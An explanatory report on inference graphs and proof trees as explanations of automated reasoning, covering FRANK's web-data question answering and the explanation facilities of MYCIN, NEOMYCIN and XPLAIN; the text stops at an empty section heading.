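# Inference graphs and proof trees as explanations of how a system reached its answer

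## What an inference graph is and how a proof tree is taken from it

An inference graph is a record of how a reasoning system worked on a question. Many such systems split a hard question into smaller ones, and keep splitting until they can look up the answers in a database or a document, or ask the user for them. They then combine these answers until they can answer the original question. The inference graph records the questions, the lookups, and the methods the system tried on each question, including those that failed. A proof tree is the part of the graph that supports the final answer.

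Records of this kind are among the oldest explanations in artificial intelligence. Expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a case, showed them to users in the 1970s, and question-answering programs, databases and theorem provers still produce them. A reader can check them, but there are two standing doubts. The derivation shown may not be the one the program followed, and a derivation of realistic size may be too large for anyone to read. Judging when either doubt is justified requires a fairly exact idea of what the graph contains.

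### Sub-goals, steps and lookups

*Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System* (Nuamah and Bundy, 2020) formally defines an inference graph for a program that answers questions from data on the web. The graph is acyclic and has two kinds of node, sub-goals and inference steps. A sub-goal is a question that the system must answer on the way to the main one. An inference step is a single operation, such as applying a rule, taking a sum or fitting a line, that answers one sub-goal from the answers to others. The two kinds alternate, so a sub-goal's children are the steps that might answer it, and a step's children are the sub-goals it needs. A sub-goal that the system can answer directly from a source, without splitting it further, is a leaf lookup.

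The children of a sub-goal are alternatives, so only one of them is needed, while a step needs the answers to all of its children. Nuamah and Bundy therefore call sub-goal nodes OR nodes and step nodes AND nodes. The names describe the branching below a node, not above it.

In an invented example, a system is asked whether country A will have more people than country B in 2030. Its database has neither the answer nor a 2030 figure for either country. It does have populations for 2010, 2015 and 2020, which were 10, 11 and 12 million for A and 15, 14.5 and 14 million for B. For A, the system first tries to add up forecasts for the country's two regions. It finds a forecast of 8 million for the north but none for the south, so it abandons the sum. It then fits a straight line to A's past figures and extends the line to 2030, which gives 14 million. The same method gives 13 million for B, so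 the system answers yes.

```
Will A have more people than B in 2030?           yes
  STEP compare the two figures
    How many people will A have in 2030?          14
      STEP fit a straight line
        A in 2010                                 10    lookup
        A in 2015                                 11    lookup
        A in 2020                                 12    lookup
      STEP add up the regions                     failed
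        northern region in 2030                   8     lookup
        southern region in 2030                   not found
    How many people will B have in 2030?          13
      STEP fit a straight line
        B in 2010                                 15    lookup
        B in 2015                                 14.5  lookup
        B in 2020                                 14    lookup
```

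Each line is one node, so this inference graph has 15 nodes: 11 sub-goals and 4 steps. (The southern region is a dead end. It is not strictly a leaf, since a leaf is a sub-goal that the system *can* look up.)

To get the proof tree, we start at the top and keep one step for each sub-goal, along with everything that step needs. Only A's population in 2030 has more than one possible step. Keeping the straight line and dropping the sum removes three nodes and leaves a proof of 12. Nuamah and Bundy define a proof this way, as a sub-graph in which every sub-goal above the leaves has only one child, so all remaining branching is AND branching.

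Their definition leaves a few conditions implicit. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states them in full for a program that uses a language model to search for mathematical proofs. The main question must be in the sub-graph, each sub-goal in it keeps exactly one step, each step keeps all of its sub-goals, and every leaf has a solution. The regional sum fails the last condition. Much of the search literature, including *Algorithms for Generating Ordered Solutions for Explicit AND/OR Structures* (2014), calls the same object a "solution graph". Readers can take that term to mean a proof as defined here, at least where every leaf has a solution.

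A step can succeed and still be left out of the proof. Jain and colleagues' program sometimes returns to a goal it has already split up successfully, because another way of splitting it might have a lower cost. If it does, the old split stays in the graph, unused. The same could happen with country A. If the database had held a forecast of 4 million for the southern region, the sum would have worked and given 12 million, and the system would have had two usable answers to one sub-goal. The definition of a proof allows either, so the system needs some other way to choose between them. Jain and colleagues' program chooses by cost. The cost of a step is the total cost of its sub-goals, and the cost of a sub-goal is that of the lowest-cost step under it.

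### How values move up the graph

Once the system has a proof, it can compute the answer from the bottom. Nuamah and Bundy give the rule recursively. The value of a leaf is whatever the lookup returned. For any other sub-goal, let *v*₁, ..., *v*ₘ be the values of the sub-goals under its chosen step. Then its value is

*h*(*v*₁, ..., *v*ₘ),

where *h* is the function that combines them. At the top of the example *h* is a comparison, which takes 14 and 13 and returns "yes". One level down it is a regression. For three figures five years apart, and a forecast ten years after the last of them, the least-squares line comes to

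*h*(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃) = −(7/6)*v*₁ + (1/3)*v*₂ + (11/6)*v*₃.

With A's figures this is −11.67 + 3.67 + 22 = 14, and with B's it is −17.5 + 4.83 + 25.67 = 13.

A theorem prover usually passes a status, finished or unfinished, up the graph, whereas FRANK passes a number. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), which describes a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, uses the same OR and AND rules. An OR node is complete if it has a proof of its own or points to at least one complete AND node, and an AND node is complete only when all the OR nodes under it are. So a single missing lookup makes the regional sum fail, but the sub-goal above it can still succeed because it has another step available.

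The regression formula also shows how a wrong lookup affects the results above it. If A really had 11 million people in 2020 and the 12 million in the database is a typing error, the forecast is 1.83 million too high, because the 2020 figure has a weight of 11/6. The correct forecast is then 12.17 million, which is less than B's 13 million, so the correct answer is no. Any 2020 figure for A below about 11.45 million would have reversed the answer.

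Other mistakes do not change the final answer. If the database had 15.5 million for B in 2015 instead of 14.5 million, the forecast for B would rise by a third of a million to 13.33 million. That is still below 14 million, so the comparison would still return "yes". A correct answer at the top is therefore poor evidence that everything below it is correct.

### Reading down from the answer

A reader who doubts the "yes" can work backward from it. The answer depends on 14 being more than 13. The 14 comes from a straight line through 10, 11 and 12, and each of those comes from a database entry that the reader can compare with a census. The reader only has to look at one step and its immediate children at a time.

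The textbook section *Knowledge Representation Issues*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, turns this into commands a user can type. After an answer, "how" shows the rule that produced it, and asking "how" about any condition of that rule goes down one level. "Why" goes up, and the user can type it when the program asks a question and they want to know its purpose. In the textbook's example, the program is working out whether a light in a house is on, and asks about the position of a switch. Each "why" shows the next goal up, until the program reaches the user's own query and replies, "Because that is what you asked me!"

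Users can also find an error by repeatedly asking "how", provided that they can tell true statements from false ones. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which a faulty wiring rule makes one wire's power depend on switch 3 instead of switch 1. The program concludes that a light is on when it is off. The user asks how, finds one false condition in the rule that the program returns, and asks how that condition was derived. The user repeats this until the fourth rule, which must be wrong because its conditions are all true but its conclusion is false. The user needs to know about the wiring but not about how the program searches. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, by Caballero, Riesco and Silva, describes the same target for ordinary software as an invalid node whose children are all valid. A wrong lookup trivially meets that description because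 it has no children.

This method only partly works for the two countries. In the wiring example each step is a deduction, so a false conclusion means that some rule or fact below it is false. A regression, however, can produce a false forecast from true data. Suppose all six lookups are right and A turns out to have 12.5 million people in 2030. The search for the invalid node then ends at the forecast for A, whose children are all true and whose arithmetic is correct. The error is the assumption that growth would continue in a straight line, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that a bug. Also, nobody can know before 2030 whether "14 million" is true, so the reader cannot use it to decide which branch to follow and has to check all the lookups.

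Failed branches matter most when the system has no answer. If A's past figures had been missing too, there would be no proof tree for "how" to explain. The textbook has a separate procedure for this case, which a user starts with "whynot". It looks for a rule whose conditions are all true in the world, picks a condition that the program could not prove, and repeats the search for that condition. In the house example, it ends at a switch that is down, although the program's knowledge base doesn't include that fact. In the example of the two countries, it would end at the southern region, and the remedy would be to add the missing figure.

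### Trees and shared graphs

The example so far is a tree because every node has at most one parent. In real questions, a node often has more than one. For example, the user might ask whether A will have more people than both B and a third country, C, which also has three past figures. Both comparisons need A's population in 2030. Ignoring the failed sum, a tree needs 26 nodes because it must repeat that sub-goal, its regression and its three lookups. A shared graph needs 21 because it stores the sub-goal once, with two links to it.

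The values are the same whether a shared statement is stored once or copied. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a very small proof in a logic for describing categories. From "every A is a B" and "every B is related to some A", it follows that every A is a B and is related to some A. The first premise is used twice, once to show that every A is related to some A and once directly in the conclusion. Storing it once gives four statements and writing it out twice gives five, but the inference steps are identical. Turning the graph into the tree is called "unravelling", which *Explaining Ontology-Mediated Query Answers using Proofs over Universal Models* (2022) defines as making one tree node for every path from a statement to the conclusion. In the three-country question, country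 A's population has two paths to the conclusion, so it appears twice in the tree. When shared parts themselves contain shared parts, the number of paths multiplies, and the tree can become far larger than the graph.

Someone who reads the 26-node tree may take the two appearances of "14 million" for two estimates that happen to agree. They are the same estimate, so a typing error in anything it is derived from spoils both comparisons. The shared graph shows this dependence, but it is harder to read from top to bottom because lines converge from different parts of the page.

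Sharing also raises the problem of circular reasoning. A system must not estimate A's population by adding a known gap to B's while estimating B's by subtracting the same gap from A's. *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search* (2021) therefore requires that a graph that splits problems into parts have no cycles, and Nuamah and Bundy include "acyclic" in their definition. The textbook's method is to keep a list of each sub-goal's ancestors and fail an attempt when a sub-goal appears on its own list.

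A proof tree can hide circular reasoning, because the same statement can appear in it twice at different depths. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, give an example in Datalog, a rule language for databases. A Datalog proof tree has the fact to be explained at its root and database facts at its leaves, and each node in between follows from its children by one of the rules. In the example, the rules determine which places can be reached. Place *a* is a starting point. From *a* one can get to *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b* and *c* together give access to *a*. The short proof that *d* is reachable needs two database facts: *a* is a starting point, and *a* leads to *d*. A longer proof goes from *a* to *b* and *c*, then back to *a*, and only then to *d*. Every step obeys the rules, and a proof can repeat this loop any number of times, so *d* has infinitely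 many proof trees.

Calautti and colleagues call the longer tree ambiguous because *a* occurs in it more than once with different proofs underneath. Requiring equal facts to have equal sub-trees excludes such trees, and any fact with a proof tree still has an unambiguous one. A shared graph with one step per sub-goal also excludes them, because it has only one place for the proof of *a*.

Calautti and colleagues describe another graph that is easy to confuse with an inference graph. It encodes all the possible proof trees of a fact, whether or not any program ever tried them. An inference graph records what the system attempted in one search, which may be a small part of what it could have done.

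### Faithful, complete, correct, readable

A derivation that a program shows next to its answer can be a "good" explanation in at least four ways, and it can be good in some of them without the others. People tend to combine these into a single question of whether the explanation is good.

An explanation is **faithful** if its nodes and links correspond to operations that produced this answer in this run. Suppose the system had found a published forecast of 14 million for A and used it, and a separate module then drew the straight line through 10, 11 and 12 because it looks better. The display would be unfaithful even though its total and arithmetic were correct. Checking the steps cannot reveal this. A checker would accept any of the infinitely many proofs that *d* is reachable, and the program that derived the fact did not go through all of them. One also needs some assurance about where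 the display came from, for instance that the program recorded each node as it carried out the operation.

An explanation is **complete** if it leaves out nothing that influenced the answer, which is a much stronger demand than faithfulness. The 12-node proof is faithful but not complete. The system tried the regional sum first and fitted the line only because the sum failed. If the database had recorded 4 million people in the south, A would have come to 12 million and the answer would have been no. The "yes" therefore depended on a gap in the database, which the proof tree does not show. The 15-node inference graph does show the gap, but it cannot represent the order of the two attempts. That would take a trace, which records the system's steps in sequence. The graph also doesn't explain why the system used figures from 2010 onwards or preferred this database to another. Nuamah and Bundy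 argue that an explanation ought to cover the choice of sources, the preparation of the data and the uncertainty of the result. Full completeness is probably out of reach for most systems, so it is more useful to ask which influences a given display omits.

A derivation is **correct** if its lookups are true and its steps follow. The typing error in A's 2020 figure led the system to a wrong answer, but the inference graph still faithfully records how it got there. Logicians treat the two conditions separately. In the definition that Alrabbaa and colleagues use, a derivation is "sound" if each conclusion follows from its premises, and "grounded" if each leaf is a statement of the theory that the system started from. A grounded derivation can still start from false statements, because the theory may be wrong, as it was in the house with the wrong switch. Soundness has no clear meaning for a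 straight-line forecast, since one can verify the arithmetic and still think the method is bad.

The same result can have more than one correct derivation. Jain and colleagues show two computer-checked proofs that a certain triangle has area one half. One cuts the triangle into slices and integrates, and the other halves a unit square. By their count, the first proof has 25 references to results from outside the theorem's own subject, and the second has 6.

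The last property, being **readable**, depends on who is reading the display. Most people could follow the 12 nodes about A and B. It is less clear whether they could follow 1,200, or a dozen that each need a degree in logic. Alrabbaa and colleagues, who work on systems that are supposedly explainable by design, concede that proofs can be very long and that readers who are not logicians can be unable to follow even a single step. Shortening a proof does not always help. The example could be cut to a single step, with six census figures at the bottom and "yes" at the top. That display would contain nothing false and fit on one line, but the reader would have to work out the two regressions alone.

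## MYCIN: a record of goals and rules, and the reasons it could not give

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Researchers at Stanford developed it in the 1970s. Its knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules they had worked out with specialists. A physician answered its questions at a terminal and could interrupt to ask for reasons, with commands much like the "why" and "how" of the textbook example. MYCIN makes a good case study because its developers published the structure of the record behind its explanations, long samples of dialogue and, later, a detailed critique by one of them.

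### Rules, goals and the history tree

A typical rule, number 009, concludes that an organism is Neisseria if its gram stain is negative and its shape is a coccus. The gram stain is a laboratory test that divides bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a sphere. The rule also has a number, 0.8, that represents how strongly one should believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold. MYCIN's developers called such numbers certainty factors.

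MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from the question towards the data. To find an organism's identity, it fetched the rules for inferring identity and tried them in turn. Trying Rule 009 meant checking the gram stain. If MYCIN didn't have a value for the gram stain yet, finding one became a new goal, and it looked for rules for inferring it. If there were none, it asked the physician. In this report's terms, MYCIN's goals are sub-goals, its rules are inference steps, and the physician's answers are leaf lookups.

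As it worked, the program built a record that its developers called the history tree. Each node is a goal. The node contains the number of the question, if the program asked one, and the rules it tried, with a note of whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule gave rise to a new goal, that goal became a child of the node containing the rule. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of one tree, which in plainer words looks like this:

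```
GOAL identity of the organism
  asked: question 7
  tried: Rule 009 (failed, condition 1) ... Rule 003 (succeeded) ...
    GOAL gram stain of the organism
      asked: question 11
      no rules
    GOAL category of the organism
      tried: Rule 037 (succeeded) ...
        GOAL did the patient catch the infection in hospital?
          asked: question 15
          no rules
```

The tree gives condition 1 as the reason that Rule 009 failed, but in the dialogue printed with it the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so condition 1 is true and condition 2 is false. This may only be a mistake in preparing the illustration. A reader can notice it only because the record is specific down to the condition.

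MYCIN tried all the rules it could for a goal and pooled their evidence, whereas the two methods of estimating country A's population were alternatives. In one published session, the physician had suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3. Rule 021 raised the total to 0.47, Rule 084 to 0.55 and Rule 003 to 0.74. A proof tree keeps one step per sub-goal, so it would have to drop most of this evidence and could not account for the 0.74. It would also hide that Bacteroides, another kind of bacterium, scored almost as high, at 0.7. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was E. coli, it listed all three rules with their running totals. The user could ask about Bacteroides separately.

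### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the system's developers. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed in the programming language LISP the rule behind the current question. At the weekly meetings, the team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added the history tree, so that a user could climb to the top goal by repeating the command. He also wrote the HOW command for moving down the tree.

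MYCIN used templates to translate its rules into English. The rules were built from a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had a phrase with blanks to fill in. The program could therefore translate any rule, including a new one, without anyone writing an explanation for it.

The sample dialogue in Scott and colleagues starts at question 15, when MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of this query, replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037 in two parts. The first lists three conditions that are already settled: the gram stain is negative, the organism is a rod, and it is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second gives the remaining condition, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that condition holds, the rule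 concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

A second WHY moves the explanation up one goal. MYCIN needs the category because Rule 003 uses it to find the organism's identity. If certain properties of the organism agree with those of a member of its category, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.9 that the organism is that member.

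The physician then moves down the chain of reasoning and asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative. The program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). The WHY display had listed this condition as "established", and the physician learned only by asking HOW that it was the stronger of two competing conclusions. Asking HOW about the gram stain ends the chain immediately, because the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

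MYCIN could also use the history tree to explain conclusions it had not drawn. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified it, Rule 033, and replied that it had never tried the rule because the organism was already known for certain not to be a coccus. In another exchange, it explained that Rule 112 would have caused circular reasoning and offered to print the circle, which ran through four rules and began and ended with the organism's identity.

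These explanations were faithful in the sense defined earlier, because the program recorded each rule as it tried it and translated the same rule it had run into English. The routines that explained MYCIN's general behaviour, such as when it would try or skip a rule, were less reliable because they did not read the code that applied the rules. Programmers had built their own understanding of that code into the routines. If someone had changed the code without updating the routines, the list of rules in the history tree would still have been right, but the general account of why MYCIN had skipped a rule might have been wrong.

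### What a student could not learn from the rules

GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules and cases, relied on MYCIN's explanations. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recalls his surprise at how little they could help a student. A physician who already accepts a rule may only need to know that the program used it, but a student needs to know why the rule should be accepted. MYCIN treated every WHY as a request for the rule that mentioned the current goal and the higher goal that rule served. It could not answer a WHY that asked for anything else, such as a reason to accept the rule.

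Rule 543, the steroids rule, shows what MYCIN's explanations left out. It applies when the infection is meningitis and is bacterial, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It then points to E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) and Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1). WHY can display all of this, but a student may still not see what steroids have to do with E. coli.

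Clancey supplies the reason missing from the program, which is that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. He calls this kind of causal justification *support* knowledge. A student would also want to know that taking steroids is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and that the three bacteria all belong to one group, the gram-negative rods. Classifications like these are *structural* knowledge, and MYCIN had very little of it. Its knowledge base did not even include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. *Strategic* knowledge covers the plan of the diagnosis, such as when to start asking about conditions that widen the range of possible causes.

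The tetracycline rule is shorter: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline. The rule is justified because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, which people naturally want to avoid. MYCIN never contained these reasoning steps, and Clancey doubts that experts usually go through them either. When his group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

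Explaining that tetracycline discolours children's teeth would have taught the student something true about medicine but nothing about how MYCIN reached its advice, so the fuller explanation would not have been more faithful. It would still have been useful, because someone who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. Discoloured teeth matter much less, for example, if the infection might kill the child. MYCIN could not make that judgement, and its explanations did not help the user make it.

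It isn't obvious how much support to add. Each reason can be questioned in turn, and for the tetracycline rule this soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as harm to the body, so the right depth varies with the reader. The explanation may not have to be true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid.

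### How the order of the rules steered the questions

In one session MYCIN asked, in this order, about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the meningitis began in hospital, two infections of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. There was mostly no medical reason for this order. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, here from Rule 511, about neurosurgery, to Rule 578, about burns, and the numbers depended on when the developers had entered the rules. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". For example, MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids because someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543.

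The people who wrote MYCIN's rules chose the order of the conditions inside each rule. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it affected what MYCIN did, because the program took the conditions one at a time and an unknown condition could set off a new search. Rule 535, the alcoholic rule, requires meningitis, circumstantial evidence only, a bacterial infection, an age over 17 and, last, alcoholism. Putting the age condition before the alcoholism condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks, without changing the rule's logical content.

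Rules 535 and 543 both put meningitis before bacterial infection, so MYCIN determines the disease before it considers the type. Clancey found this general-to-specific order across the whole rule set, but only by drawing diagrams of how the rules called one another. A user who typed WHY saw a list of conditions, all in the same format, with nothing to distinguish the medical evidence from the conditions that directed the search.

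Whole rules could have this function too. In another session, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences, and the user types WHY three times. The replies lead through two other rules to the steroids rule. Under the first, a patient who is not compromised is not immunosuppressed, and under the second, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. These two rules evidently exist to save questions, since one "no" to a broad question makes several narrower ones unnecessary. MYCIN displays both rules accurately but never gives their purpose.

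Rule 543 is a clear counterexample to the belief that translating a system's rules into English is always enough to explain its advice. One counterexample is enough to refute that belief, so the limits of his evidence matter little to Clancey's central claim. He discusses only one program, and he had helped to write its explanations. He chose the examples, simplified the rules for print, and reports no measurements of what students learned with or without the missing knowledge.

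We cannot tell from this case how often physicians would want the missing reasons, or whether they would act differently if they had them, although a survey of physicians supported the developers' hunch that users want explanations of some kind. Teaching is also an unusually hard test because, as *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out, a teaching program cannot assume that its users know most of the rules and only need a reminder. The same chapter lists other faults unrelated to missing medical knowledge. MYCIN took no account of earlier exchanges, and some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

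### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons behind the program

The same gap appeared in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes informal trials from 1979 in which medical students and fellows used the program while he answered their questions himself. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program's code contained the reduction but not that reason. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

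The program could already give explanations like MYCIN's. If a user asked why it needed the level of calcium in the blood, the explanation was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Its account of a finished run also included bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to an internal list. Reporting those steps was faithful because the code required them, but they would only have puzzled a physician.

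The simplest remedy is to attach a reason in English to each part of the code, but someone can later change the code and forget to update the text. Swartout instead had a program, XPLAIN, write the code and record how it did so. He gave XPLAIN a domain model of causes and effects. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. He also gave it domain principles, which are general methods. With one of these, XPLAIN anticipates a drug's toxicity by looking for findings that add to a danger the drug also causes. For each one, it writes an instruction to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding.

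XPLAIN matches this principle against the model and produces two instructions, one for calcium and one for potassium. It then breaks these down into basic operations and saves the matches it made along the way. When a user asks why the new advisor requests the potassium level, the reply can therefore explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, so the advisor will reduce the dose if potassium is low.

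This reply accurately describes how XPLAIN wrote the advisor, which is a different process from the one MYCIN's history tree records. The advisor does not reason about heart rhythms during a consultation. In one example, it finds that the patient's calcium is too high and multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. A separate trace records these steps.

Working out the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the new principle, which requires the effects of the finding and the drug to add up. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis, so the drug accumulates, and that the condition belonged in a different part of the calculation. XPLAIN could not have told a user any of this, because it could not explain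 the constraints on its principles, such as the requirement that effects add up.

This approach required a lot of modelling before the program could give any advice. Swartout reports that deciding how to represent the model and the principles took a major effort, and that writing the advisor from them was then relatively easy. The advisor was still incomplete in 1983. It could assess signs of toxicity, but it had no routines for assessing whether the patient was improving or for adjusting the dose in response.

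### NEOMYCIN: stating the strategy

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* addressed the other half of the critique, the unexplained order of MYCIN's questions. It reorganised MYCIN's medical knowledge and put the diagnostic strategy into separate rules, called metarules, that contain no medical knowledge. Under one metarule, the program asks about a characterising feature of a new finding if it can. By 1983, NEOMYCIN had 74 metarules for 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis.

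*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows how this changed the answers to WHY. When NEOMYCIN asks how severe a patient's headache is, it explains that it is trying to characterise the data it has just obtained and to develop the list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The user can also ask for an abstract version, which gives the same reason without mentioning headaches. Later, NEOMYCIN asks whether the patient has been in hospital recently. MYCIN had justified its own question about hospitals with Rule 037 and a family of bacteria, whereas NEOMYCIN replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information and still has general questions that could help.

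Like MYCIN, NEOMYCIN kept a record as it ran. It noted each task it started and each metarule that succeeded, along with the hypothesis it was considering at the time. This let it give different explanations for the same task. For example, it asked Mary about fever and about her past biopsies to test a hypothesis, but it explained that fever is strongly associated with infection, while a certain biopsy finding only makes tuberculosis more likely.

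Separating the strategy from the medical knowledge took many hours of consultation with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. Clancey also warns that this approach can turn medical experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge. He acknowledges that the old format's uniform rules made knowledge easy to encode and let the team build and test MYCIN quickly when little was known about how to make an expert system.

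Hasling and colleagues also found that they had to express all of NEOMYCIN's control in tasks and metarules. Whenever an ordinary function still made a decision, the system did things it could not properly explain, so the team rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions. They add that people in trials needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategic explanations, though they give no figures.

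Even then, some of the strategy remained implicit. For example, NEOMYCIN's metarules favored related diseases at the same level over subtypes of the current one, but the program could not explain this preference because it was encoded only in the order of the metarules. Hasling and colleagues leave the reasons for that order and the justifications for the metarules to future work.

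## FRANK: an inference graph over web data, explained piece by piece

FRANK (Functional Reasoner for Acquiring New Knowledge) is a question-answering system from the University of Edinburgh. It is mainly meant to estimate numbers that no database holds, such as a country's population in a future year. It takes its facts from public web databases, such as Wikidata and the World Bank's country statistics, whereas MYCIN took its facts from a physician at a terminal and its rules from specialists. FRANK has few rules, and many of its steps are calculations. An explanation of one of its estimates has to cover data of uneven quality and a statistical forecast, as well as the logic that connects them.

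### A question as a list of attributes

FRANK represents every question as an association list, or alist, which is a set of attributes with a value for each. "What will be the population of France in 2026?" becomes:

```
subject               France
property              population
object                ?x
time                  2026
operation             value
operation variable    ?x
```

Answering the question means finding a value for the unknown, ?x. The operation "value" returns what FRANK finds, unchanged. Other operations include taking a sum, taking a maximum and fitting a regression.

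Facts have the same format. *Automated Reasoning in the Age of the Internet* (Bundy, Nuamah and Lucas, 2018) gives the example of the United Kingdom's population in 2011, where the object is 63,182,000 instead of a variable. FRANK converts whatever it retrieves into this form because the databases store their records in different ways and often leave things out. For instance, a census table may give the year once for the whole table, so FRANK has to add it to each figure.

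Some questions need two unknowns. To find the African country with the largest population, FRANK has to compare populations but return a name. It marks the country as ?x, which passes up to the next level of the graph, and the population as $y, which it uses only in the comparison.

### Four ways to split a question

FRANK always tries to look up the answer first and splits the question only if that fails. Nuamah and Bundy list four ways of splitting it.

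To split a query by time, FRANK finds the answers for other years, fits a regression to them and uses it to estimate the value for the year in question. To split by place, it divides a region into its parts, finds an answer for each part and combines the answers, for example by adding them or picking the largest. FRANK can also unpack a nested query, such as one about the population of the European country with the highest GDP, by solving the inner question first. Nuamah and Bundy call this normalisation. The fourth kind is for comparisons, where FRANK must find both values before it can determine which is greater.

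Writing in 2018, Bundy and colleagues work through a question that needs several of these: which African country will have the largest population in 2021? No database has the answer, so FRANK first finds the set of countries in Africa. It then looks for each country's 2021 population and finds none. It therefore collects each country's census figures from 1901 to 2011, fits a regression and extends it to 2021. Finally, it takes the maximum and returns that country's name. A single graph contains the lookups, the set operation, dozens of regressions and the comparison.

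The shape of the graph depends on what the databases contain when the user asks. If one of them held a published forecast for France in 2026, FRANK would return that figure, and the graph would be a single lookup. The same question could therefore have a different explanation a month later, and both explanations could be faithful.

### Carrying uncertainty upward

FRANK gives each numerical answer an error bar to show how far off it might be. A probability would not be much use, because the chance that the United Kingdom's population in 2025 is exactly the number FRANK returns is practically zero. FRANK treats each number as the mean of a normal distribution (a bell curve) and uses the standard deviation as the error bar. If the distribution is right, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time.

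FRANK stores the error in the graph as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Nuamah and Bundy (2018), in *Calculating Error Bars on Inferences from Web Data*, give the example of a database with a coefficient of 0.5%. A population of 63 million from that database has an error bar of about 0.32 million. Because the coefficient is relative, FRANK can use it for both populations and GDP figures. Each database starts with a default coefficient, which FRANK adjusts according to how well the database agrees with the others. Agreement is imperfect evidence of accuracy, since two databases may have copied the same wrong figure.

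The invented countries A and B show how errors move up a graph. Suppose every census figure has a coefficient of 0.5% and the errors are independent. A's figures of 10, 11 and 12 million then have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.055 and 0.06 million. The regression multiplies the figures by −7/6, 1/3 and 11/6, so by the usual rule for independent errors the standard deviation of the forecast is

√[(7/6 × 0.05)² + (1/3 × 0.055)² + (11/6 × 0.06)²] ≈ 0.13 million.

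The relative error has risen from 0.5% to 0.9%. The same calculation for B gives 13 million, plus or minus 0.16 million. The two forecasts are a million apart, so errors of this size are very unlikely to change the answer.

Those error bars include only the errors in the census figures. FRANK also adds uncertainty for the regression, but an estimate based on the points' distance from the line would add nothing here, because each country's three points lie exactly on its line. The error bars therefore leave out the larger risk that growth will not stay linear.

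Error bars can also be too wide to be useful. A screenshot in Bundy and colleagues' paper shows FRANK forecasting Ghana's 2021 population as 30,034,356.64, plus or minus 32,119,461.05, a range of about minus 2 million to 62 million. A user who saw only the first number, with its two decimal places, would think the forecast far more precise than it is.

Bundy and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on 40 questions. Except on questions meant for simple retrieval, they stopped FRANK from looking up the known answer so that it had to make an estimate. They counted an estimate as a success if it was within one standard deviation of the truth. FRANK succeeded on 80% of all the questions and 70% of those that needed a prediction. Wolfram|Alpha succeeded on 55% of all the questions and Google Search on 25%. But a wide error bar makes it easier for an estimate to count as a success. With the bar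 in the Ghana screenshot, a forecast of 30 million would succeed even if the true figure were 60 million. Reporting the size of the errors separately would have been better.

The method is also less useful when the answer is a name. If the question is which African country has the most people, FRANK can return the coefficient for the winning country's population, but this measures uncertainty about that population, not the chance that another country has more people. Bundy and colleagues left uncertainty about non-numerical answers to future work.

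### The explanation blanket

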